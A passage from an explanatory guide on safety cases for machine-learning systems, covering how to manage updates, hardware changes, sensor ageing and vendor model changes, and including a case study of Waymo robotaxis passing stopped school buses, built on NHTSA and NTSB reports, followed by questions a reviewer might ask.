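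| Retrained network | Every test result and proof for the old weights | Verification on data the developers have not seen |
| New chip | Timing limits and, through rounding, the network's outputs | Worst-case timing and a comparison of outputs |
| Ageing sensor | Detection distance and alarm thresholds | Scheduled measurements against a known target |
| Vendor's model update | Potentially every claim about the model | Acceptance tests before the update reaches the machine |
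| Changed environment | Assumptions about the operating domain | Hazard analysis and tests in the new conditions |

Under AMLAS, engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update and check that the network suits its hardware. They also have to monitor whether the main assumptions hold during operation. For example, a car whose detector works only in daylight would measure the light and hand control to its driver when it became too dark.

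Ageing is easy to overlook because no single event triggers the procedure. If the robot's scanner can detect people up to 4 metres away when new and loses 5% of its range each year, its range will fall below 3.2 metres during the fifth year.

Vendors can also change a model without telling the owner. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes updates that alter the recommendations an operator sees, and new features that vendors switch on in a product the utility approved two years earlier. These changes may never go through the utility's change process. The paper relates them to CIP-010, NERC's standard on configuration changes, and suggests asking which changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions can alter behaviour. An owner can require advance notice and a fixed model version in the contract. Running the same test inputs every day helps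 reveal unannounced updates, although a small set may miss one.

A staged release limits the harm from common faults much better than from rare ones. Suppose an update makes each robot do something dangerous once in 1,000 hours on average. Ten robots working around the clock would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault within 12.5 days. If the fault caused danger only once in 100,000 hours, 1,000 robots would need 12.5 days to have the same chance of exposing it, and by then the update might be on the entire fleet.

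Rolling back an update needs its own test, because the old version may not work with a new sensor and may bring back a fault that the update fixed.

### Frozen models and learning in use

Reviewers can examine the same controller that will run in service if its network is frozen. A safety case for a network that learns in use would have to cover every version learning could produce. AMLAS focuses on models whose training ends before deployment, and the UN rules for driverless vehicles bar learning while driving.

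Limited adaptation is easier to justify. The warehouse robot could estimate its braking strength after each stop and automatically lower the value in its filter, which would make it brake earlier. Raising the value would require an engineer's approval and new tests. The proof would then have to cover every permitted value, but not the method of choosing one. A learned route planner could also change more freely with an independent filter in place, as long as the new planner did not trigger the filter far more often.

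### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. A safety case for a robotaxi there needs a claim that the car will do so. In autumn 2025, evidence from Waymo's cars in service contradicted that claim.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of a fault that followed a software update. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its signals were still active. A change procedure that tested only the prediction software could easily have missed this, because the fault appeared in an unchanged feature that used the predictions.

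| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Georgia |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a bus in Austin |
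| 9 November | NHTSA announces a new query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first event, but the fix took eight weeks to reach every car. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, so these events would not have shown up in its crash statistics.

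The public counts differ because they cover different periods and places. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents documented by Austin's school district. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that five incidents occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 by January. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

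The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Fixing the prediction fault could not have prevented this. The claim that the car stays stopped also depends on the assistants, so Waymo needed evidence about how often they answer correctly.

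Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. That may be true, but a claim that the cars obey the law needs different evidence, and the January incident contradicted that claim.

NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is good evidence that the problem continued, but it does not show that the rate rose, because the fleet was growing and the period after the fix was longer. NHTSA will examine the causes and has not yet found the remedy inadequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging,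 though the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. A better indicator would be violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, which Waymo could calculate from its own recordings.

The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school. Such a restriction removes most of the danger while engineers look for the cause, though it prevents some journeys. Waymo took a similar step in June 2026, when it recalled 3,871 driving systems that could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed. It changed where and how the cars operated while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). In November, after further encounters with construction zones, California ordered the cars off its freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*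 (2026).

### Questions for a reviewer

- Which machine, software version and operating domain does the top claim cover?
- Do the tests reach the limits of that domain, including combinations such as top speed with the heaviest load?
- Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and who checks it in service?
- Which pieces of evidence share a sensor, data set, simulator or team?
- What objections have reviewers raised, and which are still unanswered?
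- What has changed since the tests, including at suppliers and among the people who assist the machine?
- What observation would make the owner withdraw a claim, and how quickly could the owner restrict or stop every machine?
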